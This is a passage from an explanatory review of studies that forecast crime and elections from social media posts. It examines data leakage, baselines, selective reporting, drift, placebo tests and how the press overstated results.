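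The tweet variable was the logarithm of the number of geotagged tweets sent from a tract between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The venue variables counted restaurants, schools, shops and other places, 47,113 in all. The taxi variable, based on 70 million trips, averaged the previous week's crimes in the tracts that passengers came from, weighted by each tract's share of arrivals. If 60 percent of arrivals came from a tract with ten crimes and 40 percent from one with five, the variable equaled $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 5 = 8$.

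The next table gives the mean squared error (the square of the RMSE) for property crime in the two test weeks. Random forests and gradient boosting combine many decision trees, so they can learn relationships that aren't straight lines.

| Data added to the census | Linear regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.35 | 1.94 | 1.88 |
| Venues | 4.93 | 1.87 | 1.89 |
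| Taxi trips | 4.27 | 1.93 | 1.90 |
| Tweets | 4.65 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Taxi trips and tweets | 4.31 | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| All three | 4.22 | 1.97 | 1.92 |

In the linear regression, tweets cut the error by 13 percent, taxi trips by 20 percent and venues by 8 percent. But gradient boosting with census data alone was far more accurate than any linear model, and adding any of the other data made it slightly worse. The best result in the table, from a random forest with taxi trips and tweets, had an error 1.3 percent lower than the best census-only model. The typical miss fell from 1.37 crimes per tract per week to 1.36. The researchers compared 64 combinations of model and data on the same two weeks, so a lead that small could easily be due to chance.

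Tweets helped even less with violent crime. The best census-only model had an error of 0.453, and adding tweets raised it to 0.455. The best model overall (0.451) used venues and taxi trips but no tweets. Vomfell and colleagues conclude that data on human behaviour are "crucial to predicting crime". Their results support this for the simpler models but hardly for the most accurate ones.

The baseline was also missing the most useful predictor, each tract's own past crime. This favours taxis in the comparison, because the taxi variable includes last week's crimes from other tracts, while the tweet variable includes no crime data. One of the eight models learned a separate level of crime for each tract from the 24 weeks of records. Adding tweets to that model raised its error for violent crime from 0.474 to 0.476. Its property crime predictions were too poor with any data for a useful comparison.

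### Complaints about graffiti and litter in London

In *Crime Sensing with Big Data* (2016), Matthew Williams, Pete Burnap and Luke Sloan of Cardiff University used the content of tweets. They objected that Gerber's topics had no theory behind them, so nobody could explain why "Ukrainian" and "village" should be associated with prostitution. They started instead from the "broken windows" theory, which holds that visible decay such as graffiti and litter leads to more crime.

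The researchers took descriptions of decay from interviews with residents and had 700 online workers check them. They then searched for the key terms in 8.4 million tweets posted in 28 of London's 32 boroughs between August 2013 and August 2014. For nine types of crime, they related the number of crimes police recorded in each borough each month to census data, the number of tweets and the number of tweets about decay.

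Adding the two Twitter variables raised the share of variance explained for all nine types of crime, for example from 48 to 67 percent for burglary in homes and from 50 to 71 percent for violence. But a simple count of residents might have produced much of the same gain. Boroughs with more people have more crimes, and the census variables covered characteristics such as unemployment but not population. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the monthly number of tweets probably stood in for population density.

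The results for tweets about decay depended on the borough. Across all 28, more of these tweets went with less crime, the opposite of what the theory suggests. The team then split the boroughs into those above and below the average crime level:

| | More tweets about decay went with |
|---|---|
| Low-crime boroughs | more criminal damage, theft from vehicles, drug possession and violence |
| High-crime boroughs | less burglary in homes, burglary in businesses and theft of vehicles |

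The researchers had expected a split like this, because earlier work on community meetings found that residents of quieter areas complain more. People in high-crime areas may stop noticing litter and graffiti, or see no point in tweeting about them. The same tweet would therefore raise the predicted risk in one borough and lower it in another, and only police records show a forecaster which kind of borough it is.

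The London models also show correlations rather than forecasts, because the researchers matched tweets with crimes in the same month and kept no data back for testing. The models worked less well when they used tweets from earlier months to predict crime. Their predictions covered whole boroughs, which average about a quarter of a million residents and are far too large to guide a patrol. The researchers had to use such large areas because many of the tweets had only a rough location, such as the one in the user's profile.

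Even the direction of the link between tweet counts and crime varies between studies. In London, more tweets went with more violence. Williams and colleagues contrast this with a 2014 study by Johannes Bendler and others, which counted tweets by the hour and found more assaults and thefts where there were fewer tweets. Hourly counts roughly reflect who is on the street, while monthly counts mostly reflect how many people live in or visit an area.

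Neither the London study nor the New York study repeated Gerber's test in another city. A repeat would need his topic model, a map of past crime as the baseline, and a later month of crimes to test the forecasts against. Williams and colleagues describe their results as supporting his, but they had neither the baseline nor the later month.

### Mood, protests and football

If people's mood on Twitter changes around the time of a crime, sentiment might help to predict the next one. In *Psychological Effects of Urban Crime Gleaned from Social Media*, Delgado Valdes, Eisenstein and De Choudhury (2015) looked for such a change in Atlanta, using 518,928 geotagged tweets from October to December 2014 and police reports of homicide, robbery, aggravated assault and burglary. For each crime, they compared tweets from the same small area in the seven days before and the seven days after, counting words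 that express anger, anxiety, sadness or negative emotion in general.

The researchers shuffled the dates of the crimes and repeated the comparison fifty times to see how large a difference chance would produce. For all four types of crime, the real differences were no larger than those from the shuffled dates.

The researchers did find a link over a longer period. Areas with more crime from January to early October had more negative tweets later in the year, even after accounting for income, education and other characteristics. Adding past crime raised the share of variance explained from 32 to 42 percent for negative emotion and from 41 to 45 percent for anger. But this analysis used crime to predict tweets. If the mood of an area mainly reflects its crime over the past year, a forecaster who already has the crime records will learn little from the tweets.

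Sporting events seem more promising, since Gerber had suggested that rowdy fans might explain why damage clustered around Chicago's arena. *Predicting Tweet Posting Behavior on Citizen Security* (Pulido and Gómez, 2024) included football matches and street protests in a model for Bogotá, using 1.7 million tweets from March 2019 to April 2020. The model predicts how many tweets about safety people will post each hour, not how many crimes will happen. In the nine-day forecast shown in detail, protests raised the predicted number considerably, while matches between the city's two main teams made little difference. The model followed the daily pattern but underestimated the peaks.

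In Bogotá, a surge of worried tweets was often a sign of a march, which may or may not come with more crime, so a crime forecaster could misread such a surge.

### Hate speech and hate crime in Los Angeles

The US Department of Justice paid for a larger test by the research organisation RAND and Cardiff University, with Williams and Burnap on the team. For *Understanding Online Hate Speech as a Motivator and Predictor of Hate Crime*, Cahill, Migacheva and colleagues (2019) collected 1.8 million geotagged tweets from Los Angeles County between September 2017 and September 2018. They trained classifiers to find tweets hostile to black people, to Muslims or Jews, and to lesbian, gay and bisexual people. The hate crime data came from the county's Commission on Human Relations, which gathers reports from police forces, schools, community groups and victims.

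The team then compared the numbers of hateful tweets and hate crimes in each census tract. The figures below show how the expected number of hate crimes changes with one more hateful tweet, holding total tweets constant, so 1.20 means 20 percent more crimes and 0.55 means 45 percent fewer. The second column is based on all the differences between tracts and years, and the third only on changes within each tract.

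| Motive of the crimes | All differences | Changes within a tract |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Race | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Only the results for religious hate crime matched the researchers' expectations. Racist tweets seem unlikely to prevent racist crimes, and Cahill and colleagues suspect that their classifier was at fault, possibly because it labelled black users' friendly uses of the n-word as hate speech.

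A second method divided the City of Los Angeles into squares 300 metres wide and searched for features associated with higher risk. Places within 600 metres of a racist tweet had about twice the risk of racially motivated crime, and places within 750 metres of a tweet hostile to a religion had about three times the risk of religiously motivated crime. Tweets about sexual orientation were not associated with higher risk. The two methods therefore gave different results for race. The second method also linked banks, churches and passport offices to higher risk, which suggests that it was partly finding busy places, and its features did not include the total number of tweets.

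The final report calls the results mixed. The researchers did not test a forecast, because they counted crimes by year and did not use one week's tweets to predict the next week's crimes. They also had less material than planned, because Twitter banned "hateful conduct" in December 2015 and later added filters that hid abuse, and some of the users who posted the most abuse moved to other platforms.

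Their earlier study of London, which used tweets from 2013 and 2014, had produced clearer results. Cardiff University's *Increase in online hate speech leads to more crimes against minorities* (2019) reported that racially and religiously aggravated crimes rose with the number of hate tweets from the same place over eight months, and that an algorithm based on the method could help police predict spikes. The association doesn't prove the headline's claim that the tweets led to the crimes, because both could follow from the same event, such as a terrorist attack. The weaker results in Los Angeles, under new platform rules, also show that such an algorithm could quickly go out of date.

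### Police records, rare events and missing coordinates

Crime forecasts share the sampling problems of election forecasts and are also harder to check. Forecasters can measure the error of an election forecast exactly because all valid votes are counted, but they can check a crime forecast only against police records. Williams and colleagues note that, according to the national crime survey, these records include about half of crime. Police record an offence when somebody reports it or an officer comes across it, so the records also reflect who trusts the police and where officers patrol.

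Suppose 100 drug deals a month take place in each of two districts, but police patrol the first more heavily and detect ten deals there and only two in the second. A model trained on these records will rate the first district as five times as risky. If police then send more patrols there and detect fifteen deals the next month, the forecast will look even more accurate, although the two districts are still equally risky.

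Posts can share the bias of police records. Williams and colleagues point out that people who tweet about vandalism may also be more likely to report it to the police. If so, a model could predict recorded crime quite well from tweets because it would be predicting who reports crime.

Hate crime is an especially poor target for forecasts. Police Chief Magazine's *Using Research to Improve Hate Crime Reporting and Identification* explains that US states and cities define it differently, so an offence that counts as a hate crime under federal law may not count locally. Victims are often reluctant to report it. Other crimes are missing from the data entirely, as rape was in New York because the police files gave no location for it.

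Crimes are also rare in any one place. If a city is divided into 11,400 cells and 20 burglaries happen in a week, each in a different cell, a forecast of no burglaries anywhere would be right about 99.8 percent of the cells but useless to the police.

Forecasting crime in small areas requires many posts, but few posts include coordinates. The 1.8 million tweets from Los Angeles County average about 15 a week for each of the county's roughly 2,300 census tracts, and very few of them concerned crime or hate. Cahill and colleagues add that people who tag their location may tweet differently from those who don't.

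In June 2019 Twitter removed the option of attaching a precise location to an ordinary tweet, saying that most people did not use it. People could still tag photos taken with the app's camera or name a city or neighbourhood. The tests in Chicago, London, New York, Atlanta and Los Angeles all used tweets from before this change. Anyone repeating them today could place far fewer posts within a square kilometre.

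### Missing baselines and missing details

Some of these studies' weaknesses are common in crime forecasting generally. For *A systematic review on spatial crime forecasting*, Kounadi, Ristea and colleagues (2020) narrowed 786 papers from four databases to 32, published between 2001 and 2018. They kept only studies that used real data, covered at least a whole city and a year of crimes, and measured how well the forecast did. Gerber's three months of data and the six months from New York would have been too short to qualify.

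Reviewers checked 32 crime forecasting papers for ten basic facts needed to repeat the work, including the study area, the number and types of crimes, and the size of the areas and length of the periods forecast. In 21 of the papers, at least one of these facts was missing or unclear. Some papers gave the size of their grid cells without saying whether the unit was metres or feet. About a third reported the spatial unit poorly, which matters a great deal because the size of the cells affects the score.

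At least five of the reviewed papers did not compare their method with any baseline. Two of these tested kernel density estimation (KDE), which other researchers use as the baseline. The papers that did make a comparison covered different cities and periods and used different data, so the reviewers could not say which methods forecast best.

The most common measure was prediction accuracy, the share of places that the forecast classifies correctly. Nine papers used it, and several of them used no other measure. As the burglary example shows, a model can score highly on it by correctly classifying the places with no crime. Kounadi and colleagues recommend reporting several measures and checking whether the errors cluster in some parts of a city.

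The reviewers also asked the papers' authors whether they had left contrary results unpublished, and got replies for only 11 papers, a third of the total. Five authors had done a similar study before or since, and one of them had got considerably different results after changing the method's settings. The reviewers saw no sign of bias in the replies but said the question needed more work. The survey could hardly have detected much, because it had so few replies and relied on people to describe their own conduct.

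Most of the forecasts in this literature were made after the events they predict, which the reviewers call "retrospective forecasting". Readers usually have to trust that the researchers made every choice before they looked at the test data.

### A contest with forecasts filed in advance

In 2016 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, announced its Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge, a contest to forecast crime in Portland, Oregon, with up to $1.2 million in prizes. It released five years of police records in stages, the last on 28 February 2017. Entries closed just before midnight that day, and the forecasts covered periods of one week to three months starting on 1 March, so entrants could not adjust their methods to fit the crimes they were forecasting.

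Contestants could predict burglary, street crime, car theft and all calls for service. They submitted maps that divided Portland into cells of equal size, no bigger than about 183 metres square, and marked some of them as hotspots. The hotspots had to cover between 0.25 and 0.75 of the city's 148 square miles in total, or at most half a percent. That limit is much closer to what patrols can watch than the 9 percent or more at which tweets helped most in Chicago.

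The institute scored each map by its PAI and by a second measure, PEI*, which divides the PAI by the highest PAI that any map of the same size could have reached. Because the area and the total number of crimes are the same in both, this reduces to

$$\text{PEI}^* = \frac{n}{n^*}$$

where $n$ is the number of crimes in the hotspots and $n^*$ is the largest number that hotspots of that total area could have contained. If a map's hotspots contain 30 car thefts and those of the best possible map would have contained 90, its PEI* is $30/90$, or 0.33.

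The contest's target was still imperfect because it used calls for service, which are requests for police and not confirmed crimes. The car-theft category included calls about recovered stolen cars, and the data left out domestic violence, rape and stalking. Small numbers were also a problem, as the list of winners in the National Institute of Justice's *Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge* shows. Only five students entered, and four of them tied on both measures for burglary over one week and over two. Several small teams also tied for the best PEI* in the one-week burglary forecast. Such ties are likely when a tiny area contains a few burglaries at most.

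Sixty-two students, small teams and companies entered. The rules allowed any outside data, so contestants who believed that posts improved forecasts could use them. It is unknown whether any winner did, because contestants submitted maps without describing their data, and the list of winners gives only names and numbers of victories.

The available information about individual winners points to methods and data other than social media posts. The team PASDA won nine of the forty prizes for large businesses. Its method, which it demonstrated on the police records, chose the size and angle of the grid cells to make the PAI as high as possible. The software company Dataiku won two prizes, and the title of its *Rent, Rain, & Regulations* suggests that the company considered housing costs and weather.

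Gerber's method would have been poorly suited to the Portland contest, because it used the same topics for every location within a square kilometre, while the contest rules limited hotspots to a total of less than two square kilometres.

A contest also can't show what one source of data adds, because the entries differ in many ways at once. To measure what posts add, a team would have to submit two maps before the forecast period begins, made by the same method, one with posts and one without.

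## Why accuracy falls when the studies are repeated

In 2010 Huberty's model was eleven points more accurate than the rule that the incumbent always wins, but in 2012 it was less accurate than that rule. Accuracy can fall like this for several reasons, and a safeguard against one often does nothing about the others.

### Choices made after the result

Anyone who forecasts an election from tweets has to settle which parties to count, over which dates, with which search terms and after how much cleaning. For the German election of 2009, Jungherr and colleagues tried seven time windows and counted with and without the Pirate Party. An analyst could also search for party names alone, for parties and politicians, or for hashtags. Retweets could stay in or go, and the count could cover every tweet or each user once. Multiplying the options gives

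$$7 \times 2 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 168$$

forecasts from a single collection of tweets.

Suppose that tweets carry no information about votes, and that each of the 168 versions has a 1 in 50 chance of a mean absolute error below two points. A version chosen before the vote would succeed 2 percent of the time. Even if the 168 versions overlapped so much that they amounted to only 20 separate attempts, there would be a 33 percent chance that at least one succeeded. The published paper would describe only that version, with an error close to a pollster's.

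An analyst can produce a misleadingly accurate forecast without trying many versions of the search. If the count gives a tiny party 35 percent, the analyst suspects a mistake in the data and changes the search, but if it gives a large party 28 percent, the analyst accepts the result and writes it up. Gayo-Avello suspected "unintentional data dredging" of this kind behind the early successes. He also noticed that everyone who had repeated the German count on another election had kept its questionable choice to leave out the minor parties.

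The best protection against selective reporting is to publish the whole rule and its code before the vote. For past elections, an analyst can report all 168 results so readers can see the spread. Neither step improves the method. Burnap and colleagues published their British forecast before the 2015 vote and still missed by an average of 5.1 points, but readers can trust that nobody picked that figure from a longer list.

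### Too few elections

An honest record can also mislead if it covers only a few races. Tossing a coin would pick the winners of three two-candidate races one time in eight. But few races are even, and someone who always picks the favourite would get all three right about half the time if each favourite had an 80 percent chance of winning ($0.8^3 = 0.51$).

Twenty races are also too few to show that a method beats simply picking the favourite. If each favourite has an 80 percent chance of winning, always picking the favourite gets at least 18 of 20 races right about one time in five, so a method with that record may be no better. Twenty US presidential elections take 76 years. Comparing predicted and actual vote shares helps, because it distinguishes a miss of one point from a miss of fifteen, but a single campaign can still affect the errors for all parties at once.

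*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gives an example from predictions of civil war, which is also rare. One published model scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but its test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. When Kapoor and Narayanan resampled those data, the plausible range for the score was 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than the models it was compared with. Nine of the 12 civil war papers they checked gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models.

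The remedy is to test the same forecasting rule on several elections and compare its results with a baseline. If a team adjusts its method after each election, the earlier results no longer count as tests of the current method. Gayo-Avello counted 14 attempts in the early literature and judged half of them successful, a rate he thought looked close to chance. Because the 14 attempts used different methods, their combined results don't show how reliable any one method is.

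### Leakage

A test exaggerates a model's accuracy when the model has information it would not have in real use, a problem called leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight kinds, three of which matter most for elections.

Some social media forecasts get part of their information from polls. The 2011 Irish model was trained on polls of the election it was predicting, yet its error was larger than theirs. Gayo-Avello questioned the value of a method that does worse than its own training data. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that whether an input is legitimate depends on the claim being made. Polls are a legitimate input if the forecaster claims that tweets add to polls and compares the results with polls alone, but not if the claim is that tweets can replace polls. *A Systematic Review of Predicting Elections Based On Social Media Data* found little success for counts and sentiment on Twitter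 and better results for regressions trained on polls. Some of that improvement may come from the polls.

Accuracy also falls when studies are repeated on later data. Models should be trained on older data and tested on newer data. A test breaks this rule if it uses a language model whose training data included the election result, however carefully the researchers separate the tweets by date.

The third problem comes from random splits, which put posts from the same campaign in both the training and test data. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a similar problem in medicine, where models that detected pneumonia in images from one hospital did not generalize to images from another. Likewise, a forecasting model that works on one campaign may not work on the next.

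Leakage can account for all or nearly all of a reported improvement, as it did in the civil war papers. Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 of these papers and found errors in four, the same four that claimed complex models outperformed logistic regression. After correction, complex models kept a lead in only one of the four, and that lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

By May 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's running online list included 648 affected papers in 30 fields. None of the reviews on the list covers election forecasts, so the total is weak evidence about them.

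To prevent leakage, Kapoor and Narayanan propose a form with 21 questions for researchers to answer about their data and their test. Answering them would have exposed all four civil war errors. But researchers can answer wrongly, and nobody can check their answers without the code and data. A model that passes a test without leakage can also fail at the next election, as Huberty's careful work on 2010 showed.

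### Failures that nobody publishes

Suppose that 80 teams each forecast three races with a method no better than a coin toss. About ten teams will get all three right. If those ten and seven of the other 70 publish, 10 of the 17 papers (59 percent) will report a perfect record.

Gayo-Avello argued that the bias toward publishing successes reinforces itself. Published successes make success look normal, so a researcher who reports a failure has to prove that it is not a mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan point to other research finding that papers whose results do not replicate are cited more often than papers whose results do.

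How much unpublished studies distort the record on election forecasting is unknown, because nobody can count them. Critics do get published, and rebuttals of the 2010 German study became some of the best-known work in the field. An ordinary failure, such as a tweet count that misses a regional election by seven points, is less likely to be published.

A public register of planned forecasts would help, because a registered forecast stays on record even if the team never mentions it again. A determined forecaster could still cheat by registering every possible result under different names. Three two-candidate races have eight possible combinations of winners, so registering all eight guarantees one perfect forecast. Readers therefore need the full list of a team's forecasts as well as their dates.

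### Changes in users, language and platforms

A model is based on how posts related to opinion when its data were collected, and that relationship can change. Suppose party A's supporters write 40 percent of the posts and the party wins 50 percent of the vote, so the analyst adds ten points to the next forecast. By the next election, more of A's supporters have joined the platform and they write 55 percent of the posts. The same rule now predicts 65 percent of the vote, even if nobody has changed their mind about the party.

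Google Flu Trends, a tool that estimated the spread of flu from web searches, failed partly because of how its search terms were chosen. Its makers searched 50 million terms for those that best matched 1,152 official data points, and had to discard terms about high school basketball, which is popular during flu season. The tool missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, which came out of season. After Google revised it, the tool overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, at one point estimating more than double the official rate.

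Google's changes to its search engine probably contributed to its flu tool's errors. In 2011 and 2012 it began suggesting related searches and showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which could produce more searches about flu without more flu. The search data was still somewhat useful when combined with official figures. The tool's estimates of flu's share of doctor visits were off by an average of 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a forecast from older official figures and 0.23 for the two combined.

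Regular recalibration against surveys or official figures is the main defence against drift. It fails if the drift happens between two surveys, and it means that cheap forecasts from social media still depend on the expensive data they were meant to replace.

### Tweets about jobs and consumer confidence

O'Connor and colleagues reported a link between the mood of tweets containing "jobs" and surveys of consumer confidence. At first sight, this is the best-documented case of drift on Twitter. Several of the researchers who re-examined the link had earlier found that it held until 2011. They had also found a stronger link, with a correlation of 0.84, when they used a single survey question about the country's business conditions. When they added data from 2012 onwards, the correlation became small and negative.

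In *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*, Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues (2021) tried to learn why the link between tweets and survey answers had been lost, and to recover it if possible. They compared a random sample of 500 "jobs" tweets a day from 2008 to June 2014 with the University of Michigan's consumer survey. Using the original settings, which averaged the data over 30 days and matched tweets with survey answers 50 days later, they found a correlation of 0.65 for 2008 and 2009, compared with 0.64 in the original study.

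The researchers first suspected that irrelevant tweets containing "jobs", such as those about Steve Jobs, had obscured the relevant ones. They sorted the tweets by subject with a program that classified about three in four correctly. Job advertisements had the strongest correlation with consumer confidence in 2008 and 2009, at 0.71, compared with 0.17 for tweets about news and politics and −0.23 for tweets in which people discussed their own jobs. Advertisements might follow the economy because firms hire more in good times, but in that case the correlation should not depend on how the analyst adds up the words.

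It did, and so did the main result. Conrad and colleagues tried three formulas for a day's mood:

| Formula | All "jobs" tweets | Job advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tweets ÷ negative tweets | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| (Positive − negative) ÷ all tweets | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Positive ÷ (positive + negative) | 0.48 | 0.32 |

All three formulas are reasonable. If a day's 500 tweets include 60 positive and 30 negative ones, the formulas give 2, 0.06 and 0.67. If the next day's 500 tweets include 120 and 60, they give 2, 0.12 and 0.67. Only the second formula depends on how many tweets contain any word on the list. Nobody in 2010 had a strong reason to prefer one of the three, but O'Connor and colleagues would have found nothing with the second.

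The original result held up with two other word lists, which gave correlations between 0.56 and 0.66. But TextBlob, a program trained on film reviews, gave 0.18. The correlation also kept rising as the researchers lengthened the gap between tweets and survey, up to the longest gap they tried, 100 days. They could think of no reason why Twitter would be months ahead of public opinion.

Averaging over long periods makes such accidental matches more likely. Two years of daily data contain 731 days but only about 24 separate 30-day averages, and two series that each drift slowly up or down will often seem related. Conrad and colleagues therefore also counted how often the tweets and the survey moved in the same direction. The two moved together 47 percent of the time from one day to the next, about what chance would produce. From month to month, they moved together 70 percent of the time if each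 month began on the 1st and 61 percent if it began on the 2nd.

Then they calculated the correlation for each year separately, with the original word list and with two newer programs:

| | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 (to June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original word list | 0.21 | 0.66 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Vader | −0.18 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.62 | −0.04 | −0.10 | 0.35 |
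| TextBlob | −0.45 | 0.39 | −0.44 | 0.37 | 0.23 | −0.21 | 0.07 |

The correlation varies irregularly from year to year, whereas drift should produce a gradual decline, or a clean break after a change to the platform. The correlation was also already weak in 2008, which was half of the period covered by the study that made the link famous. Conrad and colleagues concluded that there had probably never been a relationship.

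The yearly figures alone don't quite prove that. A year has only about twelve separate 30-day averages, so chance alone moves such correlations by 0.3 or more. Over the seven years, the correlations average 0.30 with the original word list and zero with TextBlob. The 0.30 average would also fit a weak but real link, but a link that weak, and visible only with some tools, would be of little use to a forecaster.

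### Placebo tests with unrelated words

If smoothing and lag can create a correlation, an analyst needs to know how large it can be when there is no real relationship. A placebo test measures this by repeating the analysis with something that cannot have the effect. In the 1990s, economists tested a claim that using computers at work raised wages by running the same analysis on pencil use, which appeared to raise wages about as much.

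Ferg, Conrad and Gagnon-Bartsch (2021), in *A Critical Evaluation of Tracking Public Opinion with Social Media*, collected 1,000 tweets a day containing "Trump" from January 2017 to August 2019, scored their mood and compared it with an average of President Trump's approval polls. They tried 45 lengths of smoothing and 61 lags, which makes 2,745 combinations, and kept the one with the highest correlation, 0.516.

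They then did the same for 497 ordinary words and symbols that appeared every day in a random sample of tweets. For about 23 of them (4.6 percent), including "wanted", "enough" and "17", the best correlation was stronger than the one for "Trump".

The result for "Trump" is only just statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The comparison may also make "Trump" look better than it should, because many placebo words had fewer than 1,000 tweets a day, and smaller samples give noisier averages. In the best combination, the tweets trailed the polls by 30 days, so a forecaster who relied on it would be using today's tweets to estimate last month's approval.

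Other studies had found the opposite order, with tweets ahead of polls. O'Connor and colleagues got their best results when tweets came 20 days before one consumer survey and 50 days before another. *Public Opinion Polling with Twitter* (2016) compared tweets about Obama with his approval ratings, found a stronger correlation when the tweets came 30 days or a quarter earlier, and presented this as a sign that Twitter could predict polls. If opinion reached Twitter first, the lead should be roughly similar from one study to the next.

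Ferg and colleagues followed 4,189 politically active Twitter users through the 2016 election, so that changes in who was tweeting would not be mistaken for changes of opinion. They found a political signal in how often the users tweeted and in what mood. The finding is modest because a presidential election is about the largest event such users ever react to. The researchers write that "the jury is still out" on slower trends.

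Placebo tests are a simple way to check whether a forecast looked accurate because of a lucky choice of settings. They can't show whether a real link between posts and outcomes will last, and they need a large random sample of posts, which has become hard to get.

### Posts that nobody can collect again

Conrad and colleagues got their tweets from Topsy, a search service that Apple bought and that no longer exists. They published their code and the daily mood scores, so the correlations can be recalculated, but nobody can check the scores against the original tweets.

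Twitter's rules made this a general problem. Researchers could share the ID numbers of large collections of tweets but not the text, so anyone who wanted to repeat a study had to download the tweets again. By then some users had deleted their posts or closed their accounts, and Twitter had removed others. In January 2021 it announced that it had suspended more than 70,000 accounts that spread the QAnon conspiracy theory, so anyone who downloads tweets about the 2020 election today gets a different set than was available at the time. Suppose a collection was evenly split between candidates A and B, and 15 percent of A's posts and 5 percent of B's have since disappeared. A's share is now $85/(85+95)$, or about 47 percent.

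In early 2023, Twitter ended free access to its API, including a programme that had let approved academics download ten million tweets a month. The new prices were $100 a month for 10,000 posts, $5,000 a month for a million, and $42,000 a month or more for large customers. On the $5,000 plan, downloading Gerber's 1.5 million Chicago tweets again would cost $10,000, and downloading Bovet and colleagues' 171 million tweets about the 2016 election would take 14 years.

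Later that year, academics surveyed by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research reported that they had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of the platform. Other companies also restricted access to their data. Reddit began charging heavy users of its API in 2023, and in 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

In the EU, by contrast, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to do so. But this right covers research on risks that the platforms create for society, so election forecasting is unlikely to qualify.

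Recent forecasting studies, such as *PoSSUM* and the 2024 work on Reddit, use much smaller collections, partly because of cost and partly because a language model that reads whole profiles needs fewer of them than a tweet count does. Small collections would also be easier to archive and share, if the platforms' terms and the users' privacy allowed it.

Sharing data lets other researchers find coding errors, leakage and selective reporting. It doesn't prevent drift, and it makes it more likely that some version of a method will match the results by chance, because many teams can test more versions on the same few elections than one team could.

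### Are the limits fundamental?

Some sceptics, including Huberty, think better tools will not help much because the problem is who posts. Conrad and colleagues, like Jungherr and colleagues, object that nobody asks the people who post a common question, and they add that users write for an imagined audience. In one study they cite, 41 percent of 3,379 personal tweets described what the user was doing or feeling at that moment, and 24 percent were opinions or complaints. They could find no reason why such messages should agree with survey answers, and they quote "such designs work well until they don't", a warning from the survey researcher Robert Groves about unrepresentative surveys.

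In "No, You Cannot Predict Elections with Twitter" (2012), Gayo-Avello listed research that might change that conclusion, including the detection of sarcasm, propaganda and fake accounts, and better information about who the users are. Researchers have since used language models to make progress on several of these problems. Brito, Silva Filho and Adeodato (2023) note that almost all earlier reviews found results no better than chance, but those reviews mostly covered methods based on counts and simple sentiment analysis.

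Defenders answer that critics expect the wrong thing from posts. Skoric and colleagues, quoted in *Predicting the 2020 US Presidential Election with Twitter* (2021), argue that dismissing the data as unrepresentative misses "the dynamics of opinion formation". Michael Schober, one of Conrad's co-authors, distinguishes replacing surveys with posts from adding posts to surveys, two goals that researchers often confuse.

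The evidence for adding social media data to forecasts is better. Lehrer, Xie and Zeng (2021), in *Does High Frequency Social Media Data Improve Forecasts*, used a neural network to measure the mood of tweets hour by hour, then used that measure to forecast an index of consumer confidence. The tweets greatly improved forecasts on data outside the training period with every statistical model they used. *Social media data reveals signal for public consumer perceptions* accepts that the older correlations vanished on newer data, but finds a signal using a model kept calibrated with occasional surveys.

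Corrections can also work on heavily biased samples. PsyPost's *Twitter polls exhibit large pro-Trump bias* describes a study of 1,753 polls that users ran on Twitter about the 2016 and 2020 elections. After reweighting, the polls' results came within one or two points of the outcome. This is as much evidence for Conrad and colleagues' objection as against it, because people who vote in a Twitter poll all answer the same question, unlike people who write ordinary posts.

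The two sides disagree mainly about how quickly the gap between posts and opinion changes. If it changes slowly, a few surveys a year can measure it and posts can fill in the weeks between. If it can jump within a campaign, as the numbers of men and women tweeting did on debate nights in 2012, forecasters need polls almost as often as before, and the posts add little. Consumer confidence is a good test because the index is published monthly.

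## How the claims are reported, sold and used

One of the study's own authors claimed that tweets could have been used to predict 404 of 406 US House winners. Other people made most of the larger claims about Gerber's Chicago result. Gerber reported that predictions using tweets were better than a map of past crime for 19 of 25 crime types. He wrote that better predictions "should" reduce wasted effort and shorten response times, but he tested neither.

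### From a journal article to the police press

The news agency AFP brought Gerber's study to a wide audience in April 2014. In *Researchers use Twitter to predict crime*, Lever (2014) wrote that tweets could help predict "19 to 25 kinds of crimes" and named stalking first, although the gain for stalking was based on 11 cases. He did not mention that Gerber had compared his maps with maps of past crime. He also quoted two sentences Gerber had written about the old method as if they described the new one. In one of them, Gerber calls hot-spot maps valuable because future crimes often happen near past ones, which a reader would take as praise for tweets.

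The University of Virginia's press release correctly says that combining tweets with historical crime patterns gave better predictions than the patterns alone. But it opens by suggesting that Al Capone's career might have been much shorter if Twitter had existed during Prohibition. Capone made his money from illegal alcohol, and liquor law violations were among the few crimes for which tweets made Gerber's map worse. A caption in the copy of the release on the news site Phys.org describes the maps as demonstrating Twitter's "predictive power" for certain crimes.

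Gerber's own claims were more cautious than the headlines. "We did not address whether this reduces crime," he told Lever, and he told the university that police would have a reason to adopt the tool only if someone could show that it reduced crime. By then, the New York Police Department had asked him to collect tweets from Brooklyn and Queens to see whether the Chicago result held there.

In *Using social media to predict crimes*, an article in the British trade magazine *Police Professional*, Jacques (2017) wrote that Gerber's method was "accurately predicting 19 out of 25 crime types". Gerber had made the much weaker claim that it predicted those 19 types more accurately than a map of past crime did, usually by a little. Homicide counts among the 19 because its score rose from 0.62 to 0.63. Jacques also quotes Gerber as saying that some cities using "such methods" had seen dramatic falls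 in crime, but names no city or study. The article mentions New York's interest again but includes no results from Brooklyn or Queens.

### Polly's record

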